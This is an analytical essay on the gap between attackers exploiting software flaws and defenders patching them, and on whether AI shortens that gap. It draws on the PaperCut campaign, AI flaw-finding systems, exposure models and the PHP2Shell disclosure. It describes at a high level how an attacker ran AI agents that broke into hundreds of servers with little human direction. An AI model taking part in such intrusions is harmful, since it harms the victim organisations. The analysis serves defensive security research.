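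The calculation changes if the vendor bears only part of the loss. A vendor that expects cancelled contracts to cost it a tenth of what its customers lose will use $10,000 a day for *L*, and its threshold rises to 25%. If the chance of attack is 10%, its customers would want the defence now, but the vendor would do better to wait.

Waiting also makes less sense when attacks spread faster than the vendor can respond. After a flaw is first attacked, the chance of seeing further attacks falls by about half at 30 days and again at 90 days, according to jcmunera.pages.dev's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). An organisation that takes 43 days to finish patching is therefore still partly exposed through the first month, when further attacks are most likely. A defence started after the first attack is useful mainly if it reaches customers within days, and AI may make that harder by helping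 attackers move sooner.

Some attacks are too harmful for defenders to wait until one succeeds. Anthropic built its classifiers in advance to guard against requests about weapons, and the potential damage from such an attack can justify extensive precautions even if the chance of success is small. Waiting also fails when the vendor can't see successful attacks, as with phishing pages that completely fool a detector.

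Buyers usually can't tell good protection from bad, so they can't effectively push vendors to hurry. Suppose one guardrail company spends two days blocking the published examples of a new jailbreak, and a competitor spends three months covering the technique. Both advertise protection against the attack, but the first can do so nearly three months earlier and charge less. If customers compare only dates and prices, the careful company loses sales and has little reason to do the extra work next time. Economists call this a market for lemons. Tests on variants the vendors haven't seen would let customers see the difference, if someone other than the vendor ran the tests and published the results.

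### Remedies for each stage

A temporary firewall rule, often called a virtual patch, can protect customers during several of these delays. It doesn't speed up building or installing the real patch, but it can eliminate much of the time customers are exposed. In May 2026 the makers of React and Next.js, a toolkit built on React, disclosed further flaws. Rules that Cloudflare had written for earlier React flaws already covered some of them, according to its *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026).

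These rules work best when an attack has a recognisable form and must pass through the firewall. They are much less effective against hidden instructions in ordinary language. They can also reduce the pressure to install the permanent fix, so an organisation should set a date for the fix when it turns on the rule. Goldfarb (2026), in *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals*, similarly argues that virtual patching still depends on several layers of defence and sound application security.

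| Slow stage | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Attacks leave no trace, or nobody knows whom to tell | Log what models read and do; run decoy systems; apply new detectors to old logs; publish a contact for reports |
| Reproduce | A backlog of reports, or reports without a working example | Add staff to check reports; ask for a working example; use open test tools |
| Build | No complete fix, too many false alarms, or low priority | Limit what an attack can do; add a second check; use a temporary firewall rule; publish independent tests so that buyers can reward good coverage |
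| Test | Alarms that people must check by hand, or rare legitimate traffic | Record alarms without blocking while engineers are still building; replay stored traffic; keep a set of unseen variants ready |
| Release | Fear of an outage | Release to small groups first; prepare a quick way to undo the change; keep frequent updates out of the system's core |
| Install | Too many patches, fear of downtime, or no control over the machine | Use automatic updates in stages; patch exploited flaws first; avoid restarts; use a temporary firewall rule; isolate or replace unsupported devices |

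## Whether AI shortens the lag

AI helps both attackers and defenders, so it shortens the time defenders are exposed only if it helps defenders more. As of late 2026, an attacker with AI agents can turn a published flaw into a working attack within hours. Defenders can find flaws, write patches and analyse malware much faster than a few years ago, but AI has so far barely changed how quickly customers install the resulting updates.

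### The PaperCut campaign

The best-documented case of an attacker getting faster is the campaign against PaperCut, print-management software that many schools run on their own servers. The dates below come from GreyNoise and from watchTowr's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day* (2026), which uses data from a network of decoy servers.

| Date and time (UTC), 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes an advisory confirming that attackers are already exploiting flaws in its software |
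| 28 August | PaperCut releases a patch, watchTowr finds a way round it, and PaperCut releases a second patch |
| 30 August, 18:00 | watchTowr's decoy servers record their first exploitation |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker with AI agents opens an empty workspace |
| 31 August, 18:39 | This attacker breaks into a first real server, in Australia |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The agents begin the mass campaign and enter 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
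| 1 September, 17:01 | A Cloudflare web firewall stops an attempt |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in, for a total of at least 440 servers |

This attacker took just under four hours to get from an empty workspace to a victim's server. But others had exploited the flaws before the advisory, so the time to exploit was already negative and AI cannot have shortened it. Instead, AI let this attacker join them, starting from public information, and reach hundreds of victims in two days.

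Customers who installed the second patch on the day it came out had about three days to spare before the first of these break-ins. If the attacker had started on 28 August and worked at the same speed, those customers would have had only hours.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* (2026) concludes from files the attacker left on an exposed server that AI mainly saved human effort and did not contribute a new exploit technique. The project's notes carried over between sessions, and the attacker's tools sorted 291 failed targets by cause of failure and queued many for another try. GreyNoise's researchers said in SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026) that the great majority of tasks ran without a person, though people apparently interrupted a handful of times.

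Nobody knows how long the same attacker would have needed without AI. Skilled people can also be quick. Researchers at watchTowr bypassed the first patch on the day it was released, though they may have used AI too. After breaking in, the agents gained control of the whole network at only 12 organisations, partly because the attacker did not follow up every break-in.

### Microsoft's figure and the trend before AI agents

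One campaign can't show how fast attackers usually are. Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report*, published on 1 October 2026, argues that AI is shortening attacks in general. Microsoft's summary for security managers (2026) puts the median time from a flaw's "discovery in the wild" to its weaponisation at under 24 hours.

Weaponisation normally means that a working attack exists, not that anyone has used it. A flaw discovered in the wild may also already be under attack. The figure therefore isn't comparable with Mandiant's estimate of −7 days or VulnCheck's median of 80. The report's nearest equivalent to time to exploit is a vaguer statement that the period from disclosure to exploitation has shrunk to "single-digit days".

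DIGIT's *Microsoft Reveals How Quickly AI Is Weaponising Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the 24 hours with the 30 to 60 days that organisations can take to fix critical flaws in systems exposed to the internet. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) point out in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that a typical organisation is under attack for a month or two after every disclosure. Many of the flaws that are attacked are old. Among the detections that Microsoft linked to five leading flaws, 58% involved a single one from 2020, for which the speed at which attackers can exploit a new flaw makes no difference.

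Attackers were also getting faster before AI agents could do this work. Mandiant's estimate of the mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to −1 day in 2024, although part of that fall came from changes in sampling. Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) described a window that had already shrunk from weeks to days or even hours. By Microsoft's chronology, AI helped orchestrate a campaign in late 2025, and autonomous attacks of growing complexity appeared outside laboratories only in July 2026, so agents can't have caused most of the earlier decline. Microsoft adds that the volume of AI-orchestrated activity is still low and that people still direct most complex intrusions.

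In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of exploitation fell, but so did the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication. This is roughly the pattern to expect if AI mainly helps attackers use flaws that are already public. But the mix of flaws in VulnCheck's data changes from one period to the next, which could produce the same pattern without AI.

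*Microsoft* (Coker, 2026), an article on the report, states that break-ins through public-facing applications rose from 15% to 24% of incidents in a year, probably because attackers use AI to look for flaws. That explanation is plausible, but the increase could also reflect a change in which attacks Microsoft sees, and the share of incidents does not directly measure speed.

There is therefore a good case that AI has made exploit writing faster, but only a weak one that it has already greatly changed the average time to exploit.

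### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defenders can gain the most time at the notice stage, because a software maker that finds its own flaw can start on a fix before there is an attack. The most careful public test was the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the teams' AI systems had to find and patch them with no human help. In the final, in August 2025, the seven systems together found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43 of them. They took about 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and supplied patches for 11.

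It helped that the programs came prepared for automatic testing, so the systems could run them and see at once whether an input caused a crash. An engineer who maintains an old payroll system may have no such tests and would have to build them first.

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches code for flaws, has had success outside competitions. In 2024 it found a flaw in a development version of SQLite, a database built into many programs, and the developers fixed it the same day, before an official release. In July 2025 Google reported that its analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown SQLite flaw. Big Sleep found the flaw, and Google believes the developers fixed it before the attackers could use it. Outsiders can't check what the attackers would have done, but the case shows how AI could let defenders finish building a defense before an attack starts.

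Newer models find many more flaws. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos helped identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 22 in earlier testing with Claude Opus. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two searches may have differed in effort as well as model. Fourteen of the 22 earlier flaws were high severity, but the severity of the 271 was not disclosed.

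Software makers now routinely use AI to look for flaws. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) describes MDASH, a system in which several AI models look for flaws, check that they are real and help to fix them. Kim (2026) explains in *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* that the company has since extended its search from Windows to the Linux kernel. Harper (2026) reports in *Microsoft's October Patch Tuesday Squashes 1,413 Bugs As AI Supercharges Security Hardening* that the company's October 2026 updates fixed 1,413 flaws.

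Each of those fixes protects the customers who install it, but Microsoft's attack testers warn that a patch also points attackers to the flaw it closes. A flaw that may have been unknown to everyone before an AI search found it can then be used against any machine that is late to update. Finding flaws early helps customers who update promptly, but it may leave slower ones worse off for a time.

### Writing patches and detection rules

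Google DeepMind's CodeMender, announced in October 2025, writes patches and checks them with automatic tests before a person sees them. In its first six months it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with millions of lines of code. Human researchers reviewed every fix before submission, so the number of reviewers limits how many fixes can go out.

The open-source maintainers then have to review the fix as well. A patch with a convincing explanation and a test is quick to read, but a maintainer who receives 50 in a week still has a backlog. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* (2026) describes how frontier models have accelerated the discovery of flaws, while fixing them lags behind.

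Detection rules need less review, because a rule doesn't change the protected software. *LLMCloudHunter* (2024), by Schwartz, Benshimol and colleagues, used a language model to turn public reports of attacks on cloud services into rules for security-monitoring software. About 99% of the rules converted into working queries, and the model identified 98% of the relevant cloud commands in the reports. This could let a security team write rules in minutes that might otherwise take an analyst an afternoon.

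A query that runs may not cover the technique. The model started from the examples in a report. Human rule-writers do the same, and Uetz and colleagues often evaded their public rules. A language model can help by writing variants of the attack for the rule to catch, as in the experiment that trained a jailbreak filter from single examples. That makes a broader rule easier to write, but somebody still has to run it on ordinary traffic and count the false alarms.

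### Analysing malware

Antivirus companies have long used software to sort the files they receive, but the hard ones wait for an analyst who can take them apart and work out what they do. Microsoft's Project Ire, a prototype from August 2025, automates that work. A language model chooses analysis tools, reads their results, and records the evidence for its verdict so that a human analyst can check it.

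Microsoft tested Project Ire twice. On a public set of Windows drivers, it caught 83% of the malicious ones, and 98% of the files it flagged were malicious. The second test is more relevant to the lag because it used almost 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automatic systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for experts. In that test, 89% of the files Project Ire flagged were malicious, but it caught only 26% of the malware. It wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files.

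Detecting a quarter of the hardest malware is useful if experts can then spend the time saved on the rest. But the 89% depends on the share of files in the queue that were malicious, which the three figures together imply was a little over half. If only one file in a hundred were malicious, about 6% of the system's alarms would be correct, by the formula for false alarms given earlier. Project Ire in this form could therefore speed up the reproduce stage for files that already look suspicious, but it could not block files automatically on customers' computers. The models behind such a system have improved a great deal since 2025, so the 26% is probably out of date.

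### Removing a class of flaw in advance

AI can also remove the need for defenders to catch up with attackers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some libraries, Claude first had to fix flaws that made the proof impossible.

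Unlike a test, which checks only some inputs, a proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. A simple, trusted program checks each step, so the model that wrote the proof doesn't have to be reliable. One of the results proves that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. Attackers often exploit memory errors, and where the proof applies, using more agents won't help them find any.

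People could verify software before, but it took too much labor to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. If a model can do comparable work for over a hundred libraries in one project, developers can now verify much more software.

The guarantee covers only what the developers chose to prove. A library with no memory errors can still have a faulty password check. An application may also use the library in a way the proof does not cover, such as running it in several threads at once. The proof helps only customers who install the verified version, though a single installation protects them from the whole class of errors it rules out.

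CodeMender has done something similar but less complete. It annotated parts of libwebp, an image library, so that the compiler inserts checks on memory access. Google says these checks would have made it impossible to exploit a 2023 flaw in the library that attackers used against iPhones.

### Installing the results

AI has done least to shorten the time it takes to install patches. According to WindowsForum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026), fewer than half of the business devices in a Microsoft sample had installed an update two weeks after its release. Much of the delay comes from fear of downtime and the need to test patches, which faster coding does not remove.

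Finding more flaws could lengthen the delay in patching, but not in proportion to the number of flaws. Windows fixes arrive together in a monthly update, so installing a thousand takes little more work than installing a hundred, though the chance that one of them breaks something is greater. An organisation that uses software from 200 makers has a bigger problem. If AI leads each maker to publish twice as many updates, the organisation's staff have twice as many to test. Verizon's median of 43 days for fully fixing a flaw dates from 2025, before most of this extra work arrived.

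AI could help install updates, for example by predicting which programs an update will break, testing it on copies of the customer's systems and reversing it if something fails. There are not yet public tests of such tools comparable to those for finding and patching vulnerabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose that a new technique appears on day 0. Defenders take 10 days to notice it, 10 to reproduce it and build a defence, 10 to test and release the defence, and 30 to install it, a total of 60. Most attackers can use the technique from day 20, so the exposure is 40 days. (All of these numbers are invented.) In general,

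exposure = notice + reproduce and build + test and release + install − day on which attackers are ready

The table shows what happens if AI gets attackers ready on day 1 and makes some of the defenders' stages ten times faster.

| Stages that become ten times faster | Defenders finish on day | Attackers ready on day | Exposure in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and attackers have no AI | 60 | 20 | 40 |
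| None | 60 | 1 | 59 |
| Reproduce and build | 51 | 1 | 50 |
| Everything except installation | 33 | 1 | 32 |
| Installation only | 33 | 1 | 32 |
| Everything | 6 | 1 | 5 |

If defenders use AI only to reproduce attacks and build defences, they save nine days but lose 19 because attackers are ready sooner. Their exposure rises from 40 to 50 days, even though their engineers do that work ten times faster. Speeding up every stage before installation cuts exposure to 32 days, which is less than before AI. Speeding up only installation would have the same effect, because it takes as long as all the other stages combined.

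Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If half of a job can't go any faster, speeding up the other half can at most halve the total time. Here, 30 days would remain even if all the work before installation were instant.

A product that its provider runs, such as a hosted language model or a cloud email filter, has no installation stage, so defenders in the example finish on day 30 and are exposed for 10 days. If both sides then get AI, defenders finish on day 3 and are exposed for two days. Exposure falls by eight days for both kinds of product, but that is four-fifths of the total for the hosted product and only a fifth for the one that customers install.

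The arithmetic treats every customer as average and assumes that an attack comes as soon as attackers are ready. In the PaperCut case, the attacker with AI agents began four days after the advisory, and the reason for that timing is not known. The arithmetic also assumes that the time is spent on engineers' work rather than on reports waiting to be read.

### Lohn and Jackson's model

Lohn and Jackson (2022) reached a similar result with a model fitted to data from earlier studies of patches and exploits. Their report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, estimates how many computers are vulnerable to a flaw for which an exploit exists. A companion paper of the same title and year gives the equations.

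| Event | Share complete after *t* days | Time for half |
|---|---|---|
| Maker writes a patch, if none existed at disclosure | 1 − e^(−(*t*/18.2)^0.57) | About 10 days |
| Computers install a patch, counted from when it is ready | 1 − e^(−*t*/144) | About 100 days |
| Somebody writes an exploit | 0.135 × *t*^0.349 × e^(−0.00079*t*) | About 50 days |

A patch exists before disclosure for 78% of flaws. The model focuses on the other 22%, where writing the patch takes time. A computer counts as exposed if it is unpatched and an exploit exists, so the exposed share on any day is the unpatched share multiplied by the share of flaws with an exploit. Lohn and Jackson then changed one part of the model at a time.

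| Change | Peak exposure | Exposure on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Makers write patches instantly | About 13% lower | About 20% lower |
| Computers install patches five times faster | About 25% lower | About a quarter of the original level |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | Higher from the start | 60% higher |
| Both sides write instantly | Higher from the start | 30% higher |

(For the faster installation, the report gives a decrease of 400% on day 100, which can't be right as a percentage. The published equations imply a fall to about a quarter.)

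The last row is the closest to the situation in 2026. When attackers and software makers both act instantly, the share of computers exposed on day 100 rises by about 30%, from a little over a third to half, because people install patches no faster than before. In the invented example, the comparable change raised exposure by 25%, from 40 to 50 days. The two percentages are similar partly by luck, but the increase has the same cause in both calculations.

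The model's installation data come from a study published in 2015, and automatic updates have since become more common. Lohn and Jackson mention that installation times were already shrinking, and they warn that their parameters are too uncertain for precise answers. Their model also leaves out temporary firewall rules and starts at disclosure, so it doesn't count what defenders gain when AI finds a flaw early. These omissions probably make the model too pessimistic about defenders. But it may be too optimistic in assuming that the number of flaws stays the same, since Microsoft counted nearly 40,000 published in the first half of 2026.

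### The long run and the transition

The argument that AI will eventually favour defenders is mostly that attackers will have fewer flaws to exploit. A software maker can run the best available model on its code before release and fix the flaws it finds, so an attacker has to find one that the maker missed. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* adds that defenders can share their findings, so when one AI system finds a flaw, everyone who uses the affected software can benefit.

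This works best if AI can use up the flaws in a program. Lohn and Jackson model the number of flaws that testers find per week as

*R* = *C* × *t*^(−α)

where *t* is the number of weeks of searching, *C* is the initial rate and α describes how quickly the flaws become harder to find. For basic fuzzing, which feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, α is about 3. For a large group of human testers it is about 0.4. With the paper's other inputs, the fuzzer finds about 43 flaws and then practically stops, while the people find about 97 in the first year and more than 400 over ten years.

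In the model, when α is above 1, the search eventually runs out of flaws. A faster search finds them all sooner, so the maker can finish before release. When α is below 1, the search never runs out, and a faster one produces a steady stream of flaws that customers must patch and attackers can use. Lohn and Jackson therefore worried that a more inventive AI could do more harm than one that was merely fast.

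The Firefox results suggest that AI is closer to the human testers, since a later model found 271 flaws in a browser that an earlier one had already searched. But real programs contain a finite number of flaws. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Mythos was finding the easy flaws and that severe flaws tend to be superficial, so the dangerous ones should be found first. If that is right, defenders benefit well before anyone has found the last flaw. Proofs are a stronger reason for optimism because they don't depend on finding flaws one at a time.

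The same essay predicts that slow patch rollouts and old systems will leave people acutely vulnerable for a while, and the evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage here. They can use a new model on the day they get it, and a failed attempt sets them back very little. In the PaperCut campaign, the attackers simply queued the 291 failures on one list for another attempt. A patch that failed on 291 customers' servers would be a crisis for a defender, so defenders have to test, and AI speeds up testing less than it speeds up writing code.

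The exposure will also be uneven. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on what it calls trailing-edge organisations, which are slow to adopt new technology and defences. They may face attackers with AI long before they have any AI of their own. The education sector accounted for 204 of the PaperCut victims. That probably reflects who buys the software, but few schools have staff who can patch a server over a weekend.

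*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) treats the balance as a set of separate arguments, each of which AI might strengthen, weaken or change depending on how far it advances. That seems better than looking for one winner, because a cloud provider that finds, fixes and deploys everything itself may already be ahead while a factory with 15-year-old controllers falls further behind.

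Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long the transition will last. Microsoft expects the number of known but unpatched flaws to rise sharply over several years before it declines. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told company boards in June 2026 to act within months, not years. Microsoft also reports that open-weight models trail closed ones by about seven months at orchestrating attacks. If software makers get a strong closed model first and attackers can't get it, the software makers have roughly seven months to find the flaws and get the patches installed.

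## Whether secrecy favours attackers

When an attacker keeps a technique private, defenders take longer to notice it. But defenders keep secrets too. A software maker usually hides a flaw until the patch is ready, hoping customers can protect themselves before attackers learn of it. Which side gains more depends largely on how soon someone else discovers the same technique or flaw, and on what the people who already know about it do in the meantime.

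### Why attackers hoard techniques

Every use of a technique risks exposing it, because the victim may keep a record of the file, network request or prompt. If each use has a 1% chance of leading to discovery, the technique has a 90% chance of staying secret through ten uses, a 37% chance through 100, and almost no chance through 1,000. An attacker with a valuable zero-day does best to save it for a few important targets, which fits Bilge and Dumitras's finding that most zero-day attacks reached very few computers. A gang that attacks everyone it can find has less reason to pay for a zero-day, since attacks on published flaws still work against anyone who hasn't patched.

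Other attackers can learn from the traces too. In 2019 Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group linked to China, had been using a variant of an Equation Group tool since March 2016, about a year before the original leaked. (Most researchers link the Equation Group to the US National Security Agency.) Symantec thought Buckeye might have built its version from traffic captured during an Equation Group attack.

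Someone who finds a software flaw can also earn more by selling it secretly than by reporting it. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) note in *Taking Stock* that malicious buyers will almost always pay more for a flaw than the software's maker will, sometimes much more.

### How long secret flaws stay secret

The main risk to a hoard is rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the same flaw. Ablon and Andy Bogart studied the records of a group of exploit developers, code-named BUSBY, that held more than 200 zero-day exploits between 2002 and 2016. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after the flaw's discovery. About a quarter lasted no more than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. None of the characteristics they examined predicted how long an exploit would last. Within a year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile.

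Herr and colleagues found more rediscovery in a set of over 2,600 flaws, of which 12.7% had reports from at least two independent parties. The rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. The first version of their paper gave somewhat higher rates for Chrome and Firefox. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes soon afterwards, in *What You See Is What You Get*. Some of Chrome's supposed rediscoveries were automatic duplicates from Google's testing software or repeat reports from the same person.

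The 12.7% is not an annual rate, so it can't be compared directly with the 5.7%. Herr and colleagues also counted a different kind of flaw, those that people had reported, often while searching the same popular programs for rewards. BUSBY's members had kept theirs secret, and may have been better at finding obscure ones. However, Ablon and Bogart could see only the rediscoveries that became public, and a foreign intelligence service that found one of BUSBY's flaws would have kept quiet about it.

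If outsiders find a constant share *r* of the remaining secret flaws each year, the share still secret after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*, and half have been found after ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *r*) years.

| Rediscovered each year | Years until half are known | Still private after three years, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | About 12 | 84 |
| 20% | About 3 | 51 |
| 50% | 1 | About 12 |

Twelve years is probably too long an estimate of the time to lose half the stockpile, even for BUSBY. At a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13.5% of the stockpile each year, and half of it in just under five years. The two estimates come from different calculations. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of Black Hat slides by the two research teams, warns that the length of time examined can greatly change the rediscovery rate. Lawfare's *Adding Data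 to the VEP Debate* reports that BUSBY's rate was less than 1% in the first 90 days and 40% over the whole period.

### What AI search does to rediscovery

These studies predate AI agents that search code for flaws, and there seems to be no comparable study of rediscovery by such agents. A simple model suggests that the rediscovery rate should rise. If a program contains 1,000 flaws and a rival finds 50 of them at random, the rival will find about 5% of any secret stockpile. If AI lets the rival find 500, that share rises to about half. It will be larger if both sides use similar AI models that tend to find the same flaws first.

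In the best-known recent example, the security company Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same root cause of a serious, years-old flaw in PHP on 11 August 2026. This is only one case, and the two searches probably had more in common than those of rival governments would, because Calif was working in a programme run by OpenAI.

A higher rate of rediscovery makes a hoard of secret flaws less valuable to its holder but more dangerous to everyone else. If two governments hold the same flaw, neither has told the software's maker, and each can use it against the other's citizens. Attackers who expect their flaws to be discovered sooner may also use them sooner. Replacing a lost exploit has also become easier. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and AI agents can now sometimes do this in hours.

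### EternalBlue and government stockpiles

A government can also lose a secret exploit to theft. The National Security Agency used EternalBlue, its exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, for more than five years, according to The Washington Post. After learning of the theft, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. Attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware on 12 May and the destructive NotPetya malware on 27 June.

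If the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, far fewer computers would probably have been vulnerable in 2017. But slow installation was also to blame, since the patch came out 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. Even with the late warning, customers who updated promptly were protected by the time WannaCry struck.

Herr and colleagues use the same leak to roughly estimate how often flaws are rediscovered. Of five serious flaws in it, attackers had already found and used one, or 20%. Herr and colleagues advise treating this figure sceptically, and with only five flaws the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 62%.

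The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to disclose. Agencies submit flaws that aren't publicly known to a board drawn from several departments, which weighs a flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement against the harm if somebody else finds it. The first public count, for the 2023 fiscal year, showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws but not how many it had kept secret, so outsiders can't tell how often the board prefers secrecy.

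Lawfare concluded that if BUSBY's experience is typical, prompt disclosure has relatively low benefits. It also warned that the data were limited, and that how often secret flaws become public is not quite critics' main concern. The conclusion depends on a low rediscovery rate, so even if it was right in 2017, a board that still relies on the old figures may keep flaws secret for too long.

### What defenders keep secret

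Security vendors hide their detection rules so that attackers can't practise against them in the way Uetz and colleagues did with public rules. This also stops customers from reading a rule to see whether it covers the technique or only the published example.

AI companies have a stronger reason to keep jailbreaks secret, since a jailbreak prompt works for anyone who copies it. But other companies' models may have the same weakness, and if a company tells nobody, the others have to discover it themselves. After prompt injection was reported privately in 2022, other developers heard nothing about it until public discussion began four months later.

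Software maintainers normally use an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Whoever finds the flaw tells the maintainer, who may give the patch early to companies that package the software, so that their customers can update on the day of release. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) applies a similar approach to flaws that the company or its AI agents find in other people's software.

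### When disclosure helps

Peter Swire, a law professor, set out a general theory in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). Disclosure can teach attackers something new, and it can help defenders repair or avoid a weakness. A hidden defence works best against an attacker who gets only one attempt, and less well when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each failure and share what they learn. Defenders can offset this by changing the defence.

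Swire thought secrecy usually protects popular software poorly, because an attacker can buy a copy and test it for months. A burglar, by contrast, may get only one chance to find a hidden alarm. The same reasoning suggests that a company gains little by hiding how a downloadable guardrail works. It gains more by hiding the details of a hosted guardrail that it retrains often and that blocks users after repeated attacks.

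Disclosure can also push vendors to patch sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that at any given moment a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. For example, if a vendor would otherwise have a 5% chance of finishing in any given week, raising that to 12.5% cuts the median wait from about 14 weeks to about 5. Attackers can use the flaw during those five weeks, so a faster patch doesn't necessarily mean less harm. The data are from the early 2000s, before automatic updates were common.

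Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubt that conclusions about software carry over to AI. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, they argue that the effect of publishing research depends on what attackers would have learned anyway, how well they can use what is published, and whether defenders can find and spread a solution. Software flaws can usually be patched, but there may be no similar fix for a new way to imitate someone's voice, because it deceives people rather than software.

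The argument that secrecy favours attackers is stronger for hosted models than for downloaded ones. The provider of a hosted model can protect all its users at once, so a report of a jailbreak may help defenders even more than a report of a software flaw. With a downloaded model, attackers who learn a method from a published report may be able to use it on old copies forever.

### The PHP2Shell flaws

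PHP2Shell is a pair of related flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server that uses PHP. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP. The main account of how developers found and fixed the flaws is The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Some of the later dates below come from GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026).

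| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices signs of one of the flaws |
| 30 July 2026 | Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports a way to run code on a server, and OpenAI reports the same root cause |
| 12 October | The PHP project reserves catalogue numbers for both flaws |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record what the company considers the first attempted attack |
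| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The catalogue numbers start circulating online |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches a day earlier than planned |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to its list of known exploited flaws |
| 28 October | GreyNoise confirms the first successful attack on one of its decoy servers |

In 2024 a developer found that PHP could corrupt its own data when it ran out of memory. The security team developed several possible fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many outside extensions. The team decided by consensus and could not agree on a fix. It also knew of no practical way to exploit the problem, so work stopped and started for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

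AI helped change the team's priorities. The Foundation had PHP scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but it says later reports from Calif, OpenAI and the security company Wiz showed how serious the problem was. Calif was working in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme in which security engineers check AI findings before passing them to maintainers. Calif reported a way to run code 12 days after the audit began. The fix then became the top priority for the Foundation's security staff, and the patches came out 71 days later.

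The flaws stayed secret for most of that time. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, explains that the companies wanted patches available at disclosure because AI models can now produce exploits so quickly. Two days before the planned release, the catalogue numbers began to circulate. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif also mistakenly published a video of its exploit, and that copies spread after the company deleted it. The Foundation could not release the patches immediately because its developers were still packaging them.

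Chainguard, which distributes ready-to-run software, had received the patch in advance. Early on 21 October, it published versions containing the fix. Its customers could then update, but attackers could also study the repaired code while everyone else waited. The Foundation accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

The October repair was also incomplete. On 19 November the project patched seven more critical flaws, including one that the PHP2Shell fix had left open (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw had become public two days after the October patches, and on the morning of 19 November, 27 days later, users were still waiting for its fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Publicity can lead a team to prioritise a flaw, but it can't quickly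 supply more people who understand the code.

The case supports both sides of the disclosure debate. Without outside pressure, a small group that knew about a possible danger in 2024 left it unfixed for about two years. Once somebody had demonstrated the danger, about ten weeks of secrecy gave the developers time to build a patch, and there are no confirmed break-ins from before its release.

### What Amazon saw on 17 October

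Amazon reported that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches and three days before the catalogue numbers began to circulate. If that is correct, either someone covered by the embargo had leaked information or an outsider had found the flaws independently. Amazon did not know how the attacker got the information, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system (Riley, 2026, *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*).

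Other networks of decoy servers recorded nothing that early. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates its first suspicious request to 20 October at 21:57 UTC, about seven hours after the numbers began to circulate. GreyNoise first recorded related activity the next morning. The earlier attacker may have contacted only a few addresses, or Amazon may have recorded a request that merely resembled the attack.

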